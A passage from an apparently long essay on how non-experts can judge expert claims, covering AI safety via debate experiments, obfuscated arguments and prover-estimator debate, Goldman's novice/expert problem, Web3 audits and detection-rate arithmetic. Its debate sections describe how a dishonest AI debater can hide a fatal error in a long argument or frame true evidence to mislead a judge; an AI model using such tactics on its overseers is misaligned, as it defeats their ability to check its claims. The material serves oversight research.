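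In the early experiments, researchers gave the debaters more knowledge than the judge by letting only the debaters read a long story. The debaters argued about a question on the story, and the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which software had checked against the original.

In the first attempts, short debates of this kind did not help judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people hold longer debates, and judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consultants caused many of the errors under consultancy by obscuring the relevant evidence. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, which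 suggests that persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped their opponent.

But a judge who hasn't read the story can learn a lot from quotes, whether or not the debate improves their reasoning. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming problems where nothing was hidden from the judge. On those problems, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from debaters finding the right passage for the judge. That is still useful to an auditor who has more company documents than anyone could read.

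### Debates about unfamiliar science

The best current evidence on human judges in debates without a hidden text comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well. In one pair, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had set a record by producing 59 megajoules of fusion energy, and the false one was that it had never produced a plasma.

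Participants recruited online chose the statement they believed, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The project collected 507 human judgements, but only 172 bear on this comparison. The counts below follow from the percentages Carro and colleagues report.

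| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.25%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.61%) | 39 (48.75%) |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = .028), and the small decline with consultancy was not. The two groups started ten points apart, so the nine-point difference at the end is weak evidence on its own. The changes of mind are more informative. Debate corrected 35% of the people who started out wrong and misled 11% of those who started out right. With a consultant, the figures were 41% and 44%, which is what one would expect if people tended to follow the consultant. Confidence in the consultancy group also rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

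An accuracy of 58% is of little use to someone who has to approve a medical device. If the judges were equally accurate on sound and unsound systems, a regulator who relied on them would approve 42 of every 100 unsound systems. With 92 participants, the margin of error runs from roughly 47% to 67%, so the judges may have done no better than chance.

Carro and colleagues found some ways to improve judges' accuracy. When they put judges in groups of three and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total. In a separate condition, people who discussed the question with one another after reading the debate stayed at about 62% accuracy, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion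 may therefore make a review panel more confident without making it more accurate.

Participants in the experiment also worked under much tighter limits than a regulator would. They read about 600 words of argument and were not allowed to look anything up, although a quick search would have settled many of the questions. But the questions were simple matters of fact, and a dispute over the design of a flight-control system would be much harder to follow. No specialist had checked the statements.

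Presentation can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories and found that both rhetorical tricks and speaking order affected their verdicts. Even a judge who reaches the right verdict can come away with a misleading impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a procedure can ensure that each statement is accurate without controlling how the debaters frame true evidence. For example, a company might lose the argument over one flaw but still leave the regulator believing that the rest of the product is sound.

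### Weaker AI models as judges

Debate did not help AI models as reliably as it helped people. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge the same debates without assigning them any beliefs. Only GPT-5.2's accuracy improved significantly, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and one small model fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the larger models could already answer the questions correctly, so their accuracy had more room to fall than to rise.

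Developers use AI models to mark other models' answers during training, and a judge that accepts wrong answers teaches the model to produce more of them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate makes this marking more accurate. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. No model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. This made consultancy a fairer comparison than in most earlier work, where a consultant often had to argue for a wrong answer it had been assigned.

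Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions.

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it is sensible to ask whether a human review meets both conditions.

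Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. If the same is true of people, one independent written critique could give a regulator most of the value of a hearing. But these tasks had answers that a program could check, and a long dispute about a company's records might need the later rounds. AI companies don't seem to rely on such methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading developer using them in production.

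### When neither side can find the error

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can beat a lying Alice only if he knows which of her two counts is false. If he knows that the total is wrong but can't count the primes in either half, he has to guess.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The debater picked a subclaim that supported the false answer and had about an even chance of being true anyway, then defended it with more subclaims of the same kind. The opponent knew that the conclusion was false but could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

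Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of smaller numbers that nobody had found. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none from X upwards. One of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could use that ability to factor the number. A judge might learn to distrust this trick, but they found no comparable warning sign in the physics arguments.

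The judge can't reject every long argument in which the critic fails to find a specific error, because a sound argument can look the same as one with a hidden flaw. Suppose a sound argument has 200 steps, all of which must hold, and the judge is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the judge should be only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, sure of the conclusion. A dishonest critic can exploit this by insisting there must be a mistake somewhere.

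*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's task from finding a false subclaim to estimating probabilities. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim in the same way. If Alice has hidden an error so well that even she can't find it, she can't show that Bob's low probabilities are unreasonable, and she loses.

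For software, this means Bob can say a program probably has a bug somewhere without finding it. Alice then has to supply enough tests to make the program believable, even though any one test might be unreliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest Bob can win against a false argument without much more computation than Alice uses. In exchange, the procedure rejects some true claims, because Alice can win only with an argument that survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined this condition, and three researchers who are now coauthors found and corrected the error.

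*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler procedure with stronger guarantees. Suppose the judge will accept a statistical method if most of 99 published papers correctly support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are bad. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a bad one if he checks one of the 66 at random, and a better than 95% chance of finding at least one with eleven independent picks. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support her, a single bad one would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The procedure therefore lets Bob object that Alice's argument is too fragile, and she loses if he is right.

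They also prove that no procedure can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Doing better would require a further assumption about how people judge. Both proofs assume that the judge answers the last, simple question correctly.

Many security claims are fragile in this way. If a maker argues that a product is secure because none of its 50 components has a hole, one hole makes the claim false. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the maker would lose the debate even if all 50 components were sound. To win, the maker would need a design in which several defences have to fail before an attacker gets in, and those defences would have to be independent, unlike the seven keys on one disk. This standard would be demanding for an ordinary product, but it gives a judge who can't find the flaw a reason to withhold approval.

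### Experts with the same blind spot

Debate also fails if neither expert knows that anything is wrong. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than people. A novice can't tell whether one of its moves is good, but can have a second copy answer the move, let the two copies play to the end and count the score. KataGo, another Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones. Two copies of it would probably both have treated a doomed ring as safe, and the novice would have seen what looked like a well-played game and drawn the wrong conclusion.

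Human experts who learned from the same textbooks can share blind spots, so their agreement should reassure a judge less than agreement between people with different training. Carro and colleagues saw a similar pattern when AI judges discussed a debate in groups of seven. Groups of different models improved from 58% to 64%, while groups of copies of one model got slightly worse. The mixed groups also had varied personas, so the difference in models may not explain all of the improvement. A regulator can look for a critic from another company or field, but has no way to know whether that person shares the relevant blind spot.

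### Facts that only the company has

Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin. In the experiments with hidden stories, both debaters had the full text and could show the judge passages from it, but a company's critics usually have only what the company has published. If the company says its pump passed 10,000 hours of testing, a critic without the test records can do little more than express doubt.

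The judge can give the critic access to the company's records under a promise of confidentiality, insist on original documents, and count a refusal against the company. These measures don't help if the company never recorded the relevant fact, or if it hands over a million pages and leaves the critic two weeks to read them. If nobody knows the fact, such as how often a new pump will fail after ten years of use, the judge, not the debaters, has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

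### Witnesses, attack teams and rewards

In many courts, each side hires its own expert and questions the other side's. Irving and colleagues see this as a useful comparison, but their debaters can choose which answer to defend, and both can choose the same one. A litigant can interview several experts and hire the one whose opinion helps most. The judge or jury then sees two well-qualified people who disagree and has to decide which to believe. Some Australian courts have the experts first write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree, then question them together. This narrows the dispute, much as the halving procedure does with prime numbers, but the court still has to resolve the rest.

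An organisation can also hire a team to attack its own system. If the team gets in, the judge doesn't have to weigh two experts' opinions, but still has to decide how serious the break-in is and whether the repair works. If the team fails, the judge needs to know how skilled it was, how long it had and what it was forbidden to try. A team that may attack the website but not phone staff to ask for their passwords has tested only part of what a criminal would do.

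A third arrangement, often called a bug bounty, offers a reward to anyone who demonstrates a flaw. In 2016, the US Defense Department invited the public to attack some of its websites for a few weeks. More than 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 valid flaws. Nobody had to work out in advance which participants were competent, and such a varied crowd is less likely than a small team to share a blind spot. But the organisation that offers the reward usually decides which reports are valid and how much to pay, so an outside judge may have to settle complaints that it dismissed a real flaw.

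A judge can also infer something about what the company believes from the size of the reward. If a company offers $1 million for a successful attack and thinks the chance of one is 5%, it expects to pay $50,000 on average. If it privately thinks the chance is 80%, it expects to pay $800,000 and has good reason not to make the offer. This works only if the rules cover the attacks that matter and someone independent can make the company pay.

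If nobody claims the reward, the judge has to ask whether anyone capable seriously tried to find a flaw. A reward of $500 won't attract someone who could sell the same flaw to criminals for $100,000. Rewards also work poorly for systems that outsiders can't buy or safely attack, such as airliners.

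## Judging the experts instead of their claims

When a hired attack team fails to break in, its client has to decide whether the team was any good. Anyone who relies on an auditor, a debater or a company's own engineers faces the same question. People often answer it by judging the expert rather than the work, as patients do when they choose a surgeon. According to step 4 of the argument against non-expert review, this fails because outward signs such as credentials and confidence don't separate sound experts from unsound ones.

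### Five kinds of evidence

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gave the problem its standard modern form. A novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has to choose between them, without the time or ability to become an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that the novice may still have other reasons to think one expert's case is better. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the opinions of further experts, credentials and other ratings, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

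Suppose a firm assures a charity's treasurer that nobody can break into its payment system, but a security researcher tells her that a criminal could redirect donations. The researcher hasn't demonstrated this, because attacking the live system would be illegal and the firm won't lend anyone a copy. The treasurer can't follow the technical dispute, so she works through Goldman's list.

The treasurer can begin by asking each side to answer the other. If the researcher rebuts everything the firm says, while the firm never addresses the researcher's main point, Goldman would count this as some evidence that the researcher knows more, even though the treasurer can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth answers, because a lawyer can coach a witness to produce them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that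 a novice can tell a strong rebuttal from a smooth performance. A rebuttal that convinces a layperson shows familiarity with the subject and skill in argument, and a well-prepared debater will seem more convincing than a real expert who debates badly. The firm can also afford to hire a better speaker than the researcher can.

Credentials are easier to check. The treasurer can ask whether the firm holds a certificate for the card industry's security standard, and whether the researcher has relevant qualifications. A certificate shows that somebody thought the firm met a list of requirements on one date, which is much less than the firm is claiming. Levy adds that the treasurer now needs a reason to trust the certifier. In long-running disputes, both sides usually have excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, for example, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences before he supported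 campaigns that cast doubt on mainstream science.

Experts' interests are also fairly easy to see. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The difference needn't come from dishonesty, since companies may mainly sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well. Either way, a reader learns little from a favourable study when nearly all of that sponsor's studies are favourable. The treasurer knows that the firm wants her business. But the researcher may want publicity or be employed by a competitor, and Levy points out that each side in a dispute commonly accuses the other of bias. She would learn more if somebody spoke against their own interest, for instance if one of the firm's engineers admitted that the researcher had a point.

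### When agreement counts

The treasurer might instead ask more experts and go with the majority. Goldman shows with probability theory that this can go wrong. Let S mean that the system has no serious flaw, and let X and Y mean that two auditors have approved it. The weight of their joint approval depends on how much more probable it is for a sound system than for a flawed one:

P(X and Y | S) / P(X and Y | not S) = [P(X | S) / P(X | not S)] × [P(Y | X, S) / P(Y | X, not S)].

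The last factor compares the probability that the second auditor approves a sound system with the probability that they approve a flawed one, given that the first auditor has already approved it. If the second auditor copies the first, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and the second approval adds no evidence. The factor is also 1 if the second auditor follows the first 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same for sound and flawed systems.

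Suppose the treasurer initially thinks the system is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and the first auditor approves 90% of sound systems and 30% of flawed ones. That auditor's approval raises the chance that the system is sound from 50% to 75%. The effect of a second auditor's approval depends on how that auditor works.

| How the second auditor works | Approves a sound system the first approved | Approves a flawed system the first approved | Chance of soundness after both approvals |
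|---|---|---|---|
| Runs separate tests with different methods | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Runs separate tests with the same tools and training | 95% | 60% | 83% |
| Reads the first report and agrees | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable experts who judge separately can outweigh a larger group who follow a leader. On his account, a second expert can read the first auditor's reasoning and still add evidence by looking for objections the auditor missed and finding that none holds up.

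In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if the treasurer doesn't know how good the first auditor is. An insurer that simply adopts the auditor's verdicts may have chosen that auditor carefully from among many, in which case its choice gives her some evidence that the auditor is good.

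A non-expert can partly check whether a second auditor worked independently by asking whether they ran their own tests, which tools they used, and when they last disagreed with the first auditor, but the answers are harder to interpret. As Levy notes, good scientists depend on one another all the time, and it takes knowledge of a field to tell proper reliance from herding. Two auditors who use the same scanning program may be missing the same flaws, or they may be sensibly using the best tool available.

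### Track records with few visible failures

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a statement that only experts can assess today. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Once novices have identified a few such experts, they can reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

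The payment firm's record is much less informative. Suppose that a good firm has a 2% chance of a break-in each year and a poor firm has a 10% chance. The good firm then has a 90% chance of going five years without a break-in (0.98⁵), and the poor firm has a 59% chance (0.9⁵). Five clean years are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely for the good firm as for the poor one.

This calculation assumes that both firms notice every break-in. If the poor firm notices only one in five, it will discover break-ins at about 2% a year, the same rate as the good firm, so their records will look alike. Poor security and poor detection plausibly go together, since both can come from neglect. The treasurer could ask how the firm would know if someone had broken in, but she would again need help to judge the answer.

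People who attack systems leave better evidence of their skill than people who defend them, because others can see a successful attack. Schneier's question about what an expert has broken can therefore help the treasurer choose an attack team or an auditor, though not necessarily a designer.

Levy gives an example of a record that seems informative but isn't. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the brakes work well, you know that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that you needed new ones. Similarly, the treasurer can confirm that a consultant has installed the extra safeguards they recommended and that nothing bad has happened since, but she doesn't know whether anything would have happened without them.

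### The design paradox

The essayist and start-up investor Paul Graham was more pessimistic. In a passage quoted in *Graham on Great Hackers* (Tilkov, 2004), he argues that a company can't make its products beautiful just by hiring a great designer, because managers without good taste won't recognise one. The designer's portfolio doesn't help, since judging it takes taste, and neither do awards or previous jobs.

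Yudkowsky calls this Graham's design paradox and applies it to security in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Coral, the security professional in the dialogue, thinks that if Samsung tried to hire another Steve Jobs, it would end up with a good imitator because the executive doing the hiring couldn't tell the difference. She expects investors to make the same mistake when they look for a security expert. In her example, they choose a sober-looking candidate whose system will reject more than nine thousand common passwords. The candidate shows thirty-six of them on a slide, and one investor is impressed to find their own password there.

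Coral cites the many websites that require passwords to mix upper- and lower-case letters and numbers. "Password1!" satisfies such a rule, although an attacker would try it early. Four lower-case words break the rule, but if a computer picks them at random from a list of 2,048, there are 2,048⁴ possibilities, or about 18 trillion. Customers and investors see an inconvenient rule and assume that the company takes security seriously. Coral infers that the people in charge had nobody around them with both the knowledge and the standing to object.

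A bad password rule doesn't show that a company failed to look for an expert. US government guidance encouraged such rules until the standards agency NIST reversed its position in June 2017, five months before the dialogue appeared, so the company may have consulted a qualified expert who followed official advice. That possibility is a problem for anyone who relies on credentials. Coral also remarks that regular readers of the web comic XKCD would find the rule silly. If so, laypeople can learn to recognise at least one sign of incompetence from a comic strip, although the sign will stop being useful once incompetent companies learn to avoid it.

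Graham's own remedy for the design problem, according to notes on his talk *OSCON 2004* (2004), is that a manager who can't tell which programmers are good should become the most demanding user of the company's product. This makes sense for products whose faults annoy their users. An executive with no taste could also show two designs to a thousand customers and see which they prefer. But even the most demanding user of a payment system can use it every day without noticing that a criminal could take it over.

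In *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020), Wentworth extended the paradox to expertise in general, arguing that a buyer has no full substitute for being an expert. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* illustrates the point with Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children from the disease by giving them cowpox. The king could have paid for any treatment, but thousands of healers were offering remedies, and he had no way to tell which one worked.

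The king could have paid for a test, however. In 1796, Edward Jenner gave a boy cowpox and later exposed him to smallpox, and the boy stayed healthy. Anyone could understand that result without knowing why cowpox worked. Wentworth's argument holds only for choosing what to test, because the king would still have needed someone to tell him that a farmer's remedy deserved testing ahead of thousands of others.

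The treasurer can do something similar with people who offer to test the payment system. Suppose someone hides ten flaws in a practice system, and she hires only candidates who find at least four. If finding one flaw doesn't help with the others, a skilled candidate with a 70% chance of finding each flaw will pass about 99% of the time, and an impostor with a 10% chance will pass about 1%. She can mark the test without any expertise, but she has to trust the person who hid the flaws, and the test covers only the kinds of flaw that this person knows about.

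### Extending trust

Levy thinks every use of Goldman's criteria depends on earlier trust in this way. People check credentials, funding and agreement against institutions they already trust. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions can make the same checks just as carefully and end up with the wrong expert. Levy compares novices' judgements of experts to "epistemic trespassing", in which an expert in one field passes judgement on another. If a virologist is unreliable on the economics of lockdowns, a novice choosing between economists is unlikely to do better.

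This is a strong objection to Goldman's criteria as a cure for misplaced trust, but it matters less for someone whose existing trust is reasonably well placed. The treasurer may already have good reason to trust her bank, and an auditor the bank recommends is more likely to be reliable than one picked at random. Levy is also mainly concerned with lasting public disputes, such as those about climate change, where one side may have worked for years to make the usual signs misleading. He argues that if a criterion could settle such a dispute, it would have done so already. Many questions about a supplier have had no such scrutiny, because nobody has yet asked to see the documents.

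Levy would rather improve the signs of expertise than teach novices to read them. As trade grew more anonymous, buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller, so regulators, trade associations and stock exchanges took over some of the work of vouching for people. He wants similar arrangements for expertise. One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue proposed security competitions with well-publicised results, so that skilled people would gain status. Another replied that winners of programming contests aren't necessarily the best programmers to hire, an example of a sign that is hard to fake but may measure the wrong skill.

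Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, object that all of this treats novices as if they were alike, when they differ in how well they can assess an argument and how well they can assess its source. An honest expert addressing a mixed audience may therefore have to choose between an accurate message that many people can't follow and a simple one that better-informed people will recognise as inaccurate. Sending both could make the expert look inconsistent. *Non experts* gives the example of mask campaigns during the Covid-19 pandemic, some of which just told people to wear a mask, while others explained when and how to wear one.

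A firm's claim that nobody can break into its payment system may be a simple message of this kind. Its engineers might believe something narrower, such as that an outsider can't redirect a payment without stealing a key from a particular machine. A security specialist who saw only the simple message would think the firm incompetent or dishonest, and could be wrong. The treasurer can avoid this mistake by asking the engineers for the version they would give a colleague and passing it to someone who can understand it.

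### What users of audited software rely on

Blockchain applications offer a rare chance to see how people use published audits. They run on shared public ledgers and often hold their users' money. Many of their developers hire security firms to examine the code, then publish the reports. For *Exploring User Perceptions of Security Auditing in the Web3 Ecosystem*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 20 users for 45 to 60 minutes each in 2022 and 2023, analysed 905 Reddit posts about audits, and examined audit firms' websites.

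Most of the interviewees said they barely read the reports. Four of the twenty spent no time looking for audit results, and fifteen spent very little, usually a few minutes and rarely more than ten. Four of the less experienced users found the reports overwhelming. Technical users had trouble too. A doctoral student in computer science complained that some reports copied in whole blocks of code without marking where the errors were. Some interviewees misunderstood what an audit covers. An accountant, for example, thought it included checks on the company's finances and transactions.

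The 20 participants mainly checked whether an audit existed. When asked how to tell a good audit from a bad one, eleven said that a reputable firm was more likely to do thorough work. Yet sixteen struggled to name more than one audit firm, and eighteen generally ignored the auditors' methods and the firm's credibility when deciding whether to use an application. Twelve assumed that a firm with famous clients must be good. Three disagreed, because a famous application might already have a strong security team and leave the auditor little to find.

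Nearly all of the 20 interviewees saw paying for an audit as a sign that a company was serious about security. Payment would be a good sign if an audit cost dishonest companies more than it was worth to them. But eighteen interviewees couldn't estimate the price, and the other two gave figures ranging from several thousand to tens of thousands of dollars. One Reddit post concerned $3 million that had disappeared from an exchange certified by an audit firm, and someone planning a theft of that size could easily afford an audit at those prices.

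Anyone who wanted to apply Goldman's criteria would have found little information to use. Huang and colleagues found that 80% of the audit firms' websites gave too little information about their auditors' expertise, including 62% that gave no information about the auditors at all. Some firms publish a security score, but one application's score fell only from 90 to 38 after its operators stole the money, and a user commented that it should have been zero. A quarter of the interviewees doubted that firms would criticise the clients who pay them. The one interviewee who firmly believed the auditors were independent was a developer at an audit firm, who could watch them work but also had a conflict of interest.

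Some users did get more out of the audits. One who couldn't read the reports compared several technical people's interpretations in chat groups, and seven had learned about security from the reports. The interviewees were not typical, since all already knew about audits, 17 were men and nine were students. People less familiar with audits would probably understand even less. The study didn't measure how users' choices turned out, so it can't show whether those who relied on reputation lost more money than those who read the reports.

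### Learning enough to choose

Unlike these users, an organisation can employ someone who knows enough to choose and supervise experts but not enough to do their work. Operators of nuclear sites buy much of their engineering from contractors but remain responsible for safety. Regulators such as Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation therefore expect an operator to be an "intelligent customer", with enough competent staff of its own to know what work it needs and why, specify it, supervise the contractor and review the result.

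When a contractor calculates how long a pressure vessel will last, the operator's staff may be unable to reproduce the calculation, but they should know which operating conditions it has to cover and notice if it leaves one out. These staff are usually engineers, so the requirement shows how to manage a moderate expertise gap rather than how a layperson could cross a large one. Meeting it is also a continuing expense, because an operator that contracts out all its technical work can lose the capability within a few years as the staff who once did the work retire.

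The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a specialist's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it with specialists in their own terms. Collins had spent over thirty years following gravitational-wave physicists without doing any of their research. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist in the field answered the same technical questions, and nine other specialists read the answers. Seven couldn't tell which were the physicist's, and two wrongly chose Collins's.

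This is encouraging for a customer who wants to understand what specialists say, and Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo suggest that a capable novice who learned enough could reach this level. But it also suggests that interviews can mislead, because if someone who can't do the work can talk like a physicist to physicists, a security consultant who can't find flaws may be able to talk like one who can. The test didn't ask Collins to find a mistake in a new analysis, which is closer to what an intelligent customer has to do.

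Most customers would need far less than thirty years. The Ohio State researchers who worked alongside software engineers could follow and contribute to the engineers' discussions after one year. An anonymous reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* described a large medical equipment company that decided to take security more seriously and put a development manager in charge who wasn't a security specialist. He hired consultants for the company's projects, took training courses and went to hacker conferences such as DEF CON. After a few years he was fluent in the culture, had friends in it, and could judge consultants' work and hire real security professionals.

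The company had started with someone whose loyalty it could judge and then paid for him to acquire the expertise, which is easier than finding an expert and trying to judge both loyalty and expertise. It presumably wasted money on poor consultants while he was learning, and the reader regarded that as part of the cost. But this is one person's account, and the only evidence that the manager had learned to choose well is the reader's opinion.

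The same reader knew of another big company that had tried this. After some years, its security staff grew tired of having no influence and left for other security jobs. Coral gives a similar warning about outside advisers who have to win an argument every time they want a safeguard. The reader also thought the method would fail if many companies adopted it at once, because the newcomers would fill the conferences and mostly meet one another.

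It isn't practical for small organisations to do this alone. A charity won't send its treasurer to hacker conferences for several years to choose one payment system. Several charities could share the cost of a specialist, or the treasurer could buy through a larger organisation that already employs one, provided she has reason to trust its choice.

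## How much a clean report should change your mind

Suppose several charities share the cost of a specialist, who examines the payment system and reports no serious flaw. The treasurer can't judge the specialist's work, but she can still use the report if she knows how often such reviews miss serious flaws. In the same way, a patient can use a blood test without understanding its chemistry, as long as they know how often it misses the disease.

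### From detection rate to remaining risk

The detection rate, d, is the probability that a review finds a given flaw that is present. Let p be the probability, before the review, that the system has one serious flaw rather than none. Assume that reviewers raise no false alarms, so every sound system gets a clean report. A flawed system gets one only if the reviewers miss the flaw. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that a flaw remains after a clean report:

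p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose p is 50%, so 50 of 100 systems have a flaw. Reviewers with a detection rate of 0.3 miss the flaw in 35 of them. The 50 sound systems also get clean reports, so 35 of the 85 clean reports, or 41%, are wrong. With a detection rate of 0.9, reviewers miss only 5 flaws, and 5 of 55 clean reports, or 9%, are wrong.

The starting probability matters as much as the quality of the review.

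| Chance of a flaw before the review | After a clean report, d = 0.3 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 47% |

The treasurer could base p on how many comparable payment systems turned out to have a serious flaw, though this count leaves out undiscovered flaws. If she has no such figure, she can try several values and see whether her decision changes.

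A clean report is better evidence that a system doesn't have many flaws than that it has none, and an attacker needs only one. If a system has ten flaws and reviewers have an independent 30% chance of finding each, they will miss all ten only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If it has a single flaw, they will miss it 70% of the time.

A detection rate of 0.3 is about what medical journals have measured among their reviewers. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, one journal added nine major errors to each of three clinical trial reports and invited 607 of its reviewers to examine them. The reviewers found 2.6 errors per report on average. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing, identifies the journal as the *BMJ* and gives averages from 2.58 to about 3 for the three reports, or 29% to 33% of the errors. Individual reviewers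 varied widely, so an editor who relied on one or two might have heard about almost none of the errors.

### Reviewers who miss the same things

Hiring three reviewers instead of one helps if their misses are independent. If each has a 30% chance of catching a flaw, all three miss it with probability 0.7³, or 34%. If the treasurer initially thought there was a 50% chance of a flaw, three clean reports lower that to 26%, compared with 41% after one. But if the reviewers all miss exactly the same flaws, the chance stays at 41% however many reports she collects.

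People who work separately often make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program without communicating. On a million random test cases, their programs failed together far more often than independent programs would have. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and using different programming languages didn't prevent them.

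These experiments tested builders rather than reviewers, but a reviewer who misreads an ambiguous rule will probably approve code that misreads it the same way. The results also give some reason to pay for a second opinion, even if the two reviewers aren't fully independent. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took each group's majority answer, average failures fell from 387 per million cases to 131.

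Repeating a review with the same reviewer can add no new evidence. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model looked for a planted flaw in each of 24 programs that predict patients' outcomes. The model examined each program three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. It found 23 of the flaws every time and missed the other one every time, so the test provides 24 pieces of evidence about the model's detection rate rather than 72.

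Different AI models can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of questions. In every pair, when both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Accurate models agreed on their errors more than inaccurate ones did. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) therefore warns against having one model write a program and a similar model review it without a separate statement of what the program should do.

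### A search that missed the wreck

Crash investigators faced the same problem as the treasurer after Air France Flight 447 fell into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard. The aircraft's two recorders each carried a beacon that should have sent out an underwater signal. Crews on two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. The investigators had to decide how much this silence should lower the probability that the wreck lay in the area the ships had covered.

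Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, explain how they worked this out in 2010. They put the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 0.9, and refused to go higher because manufacturers' and operators' estimates tend to be optimistic. Earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was

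0.8² × (1 − 0.1²) + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.92.

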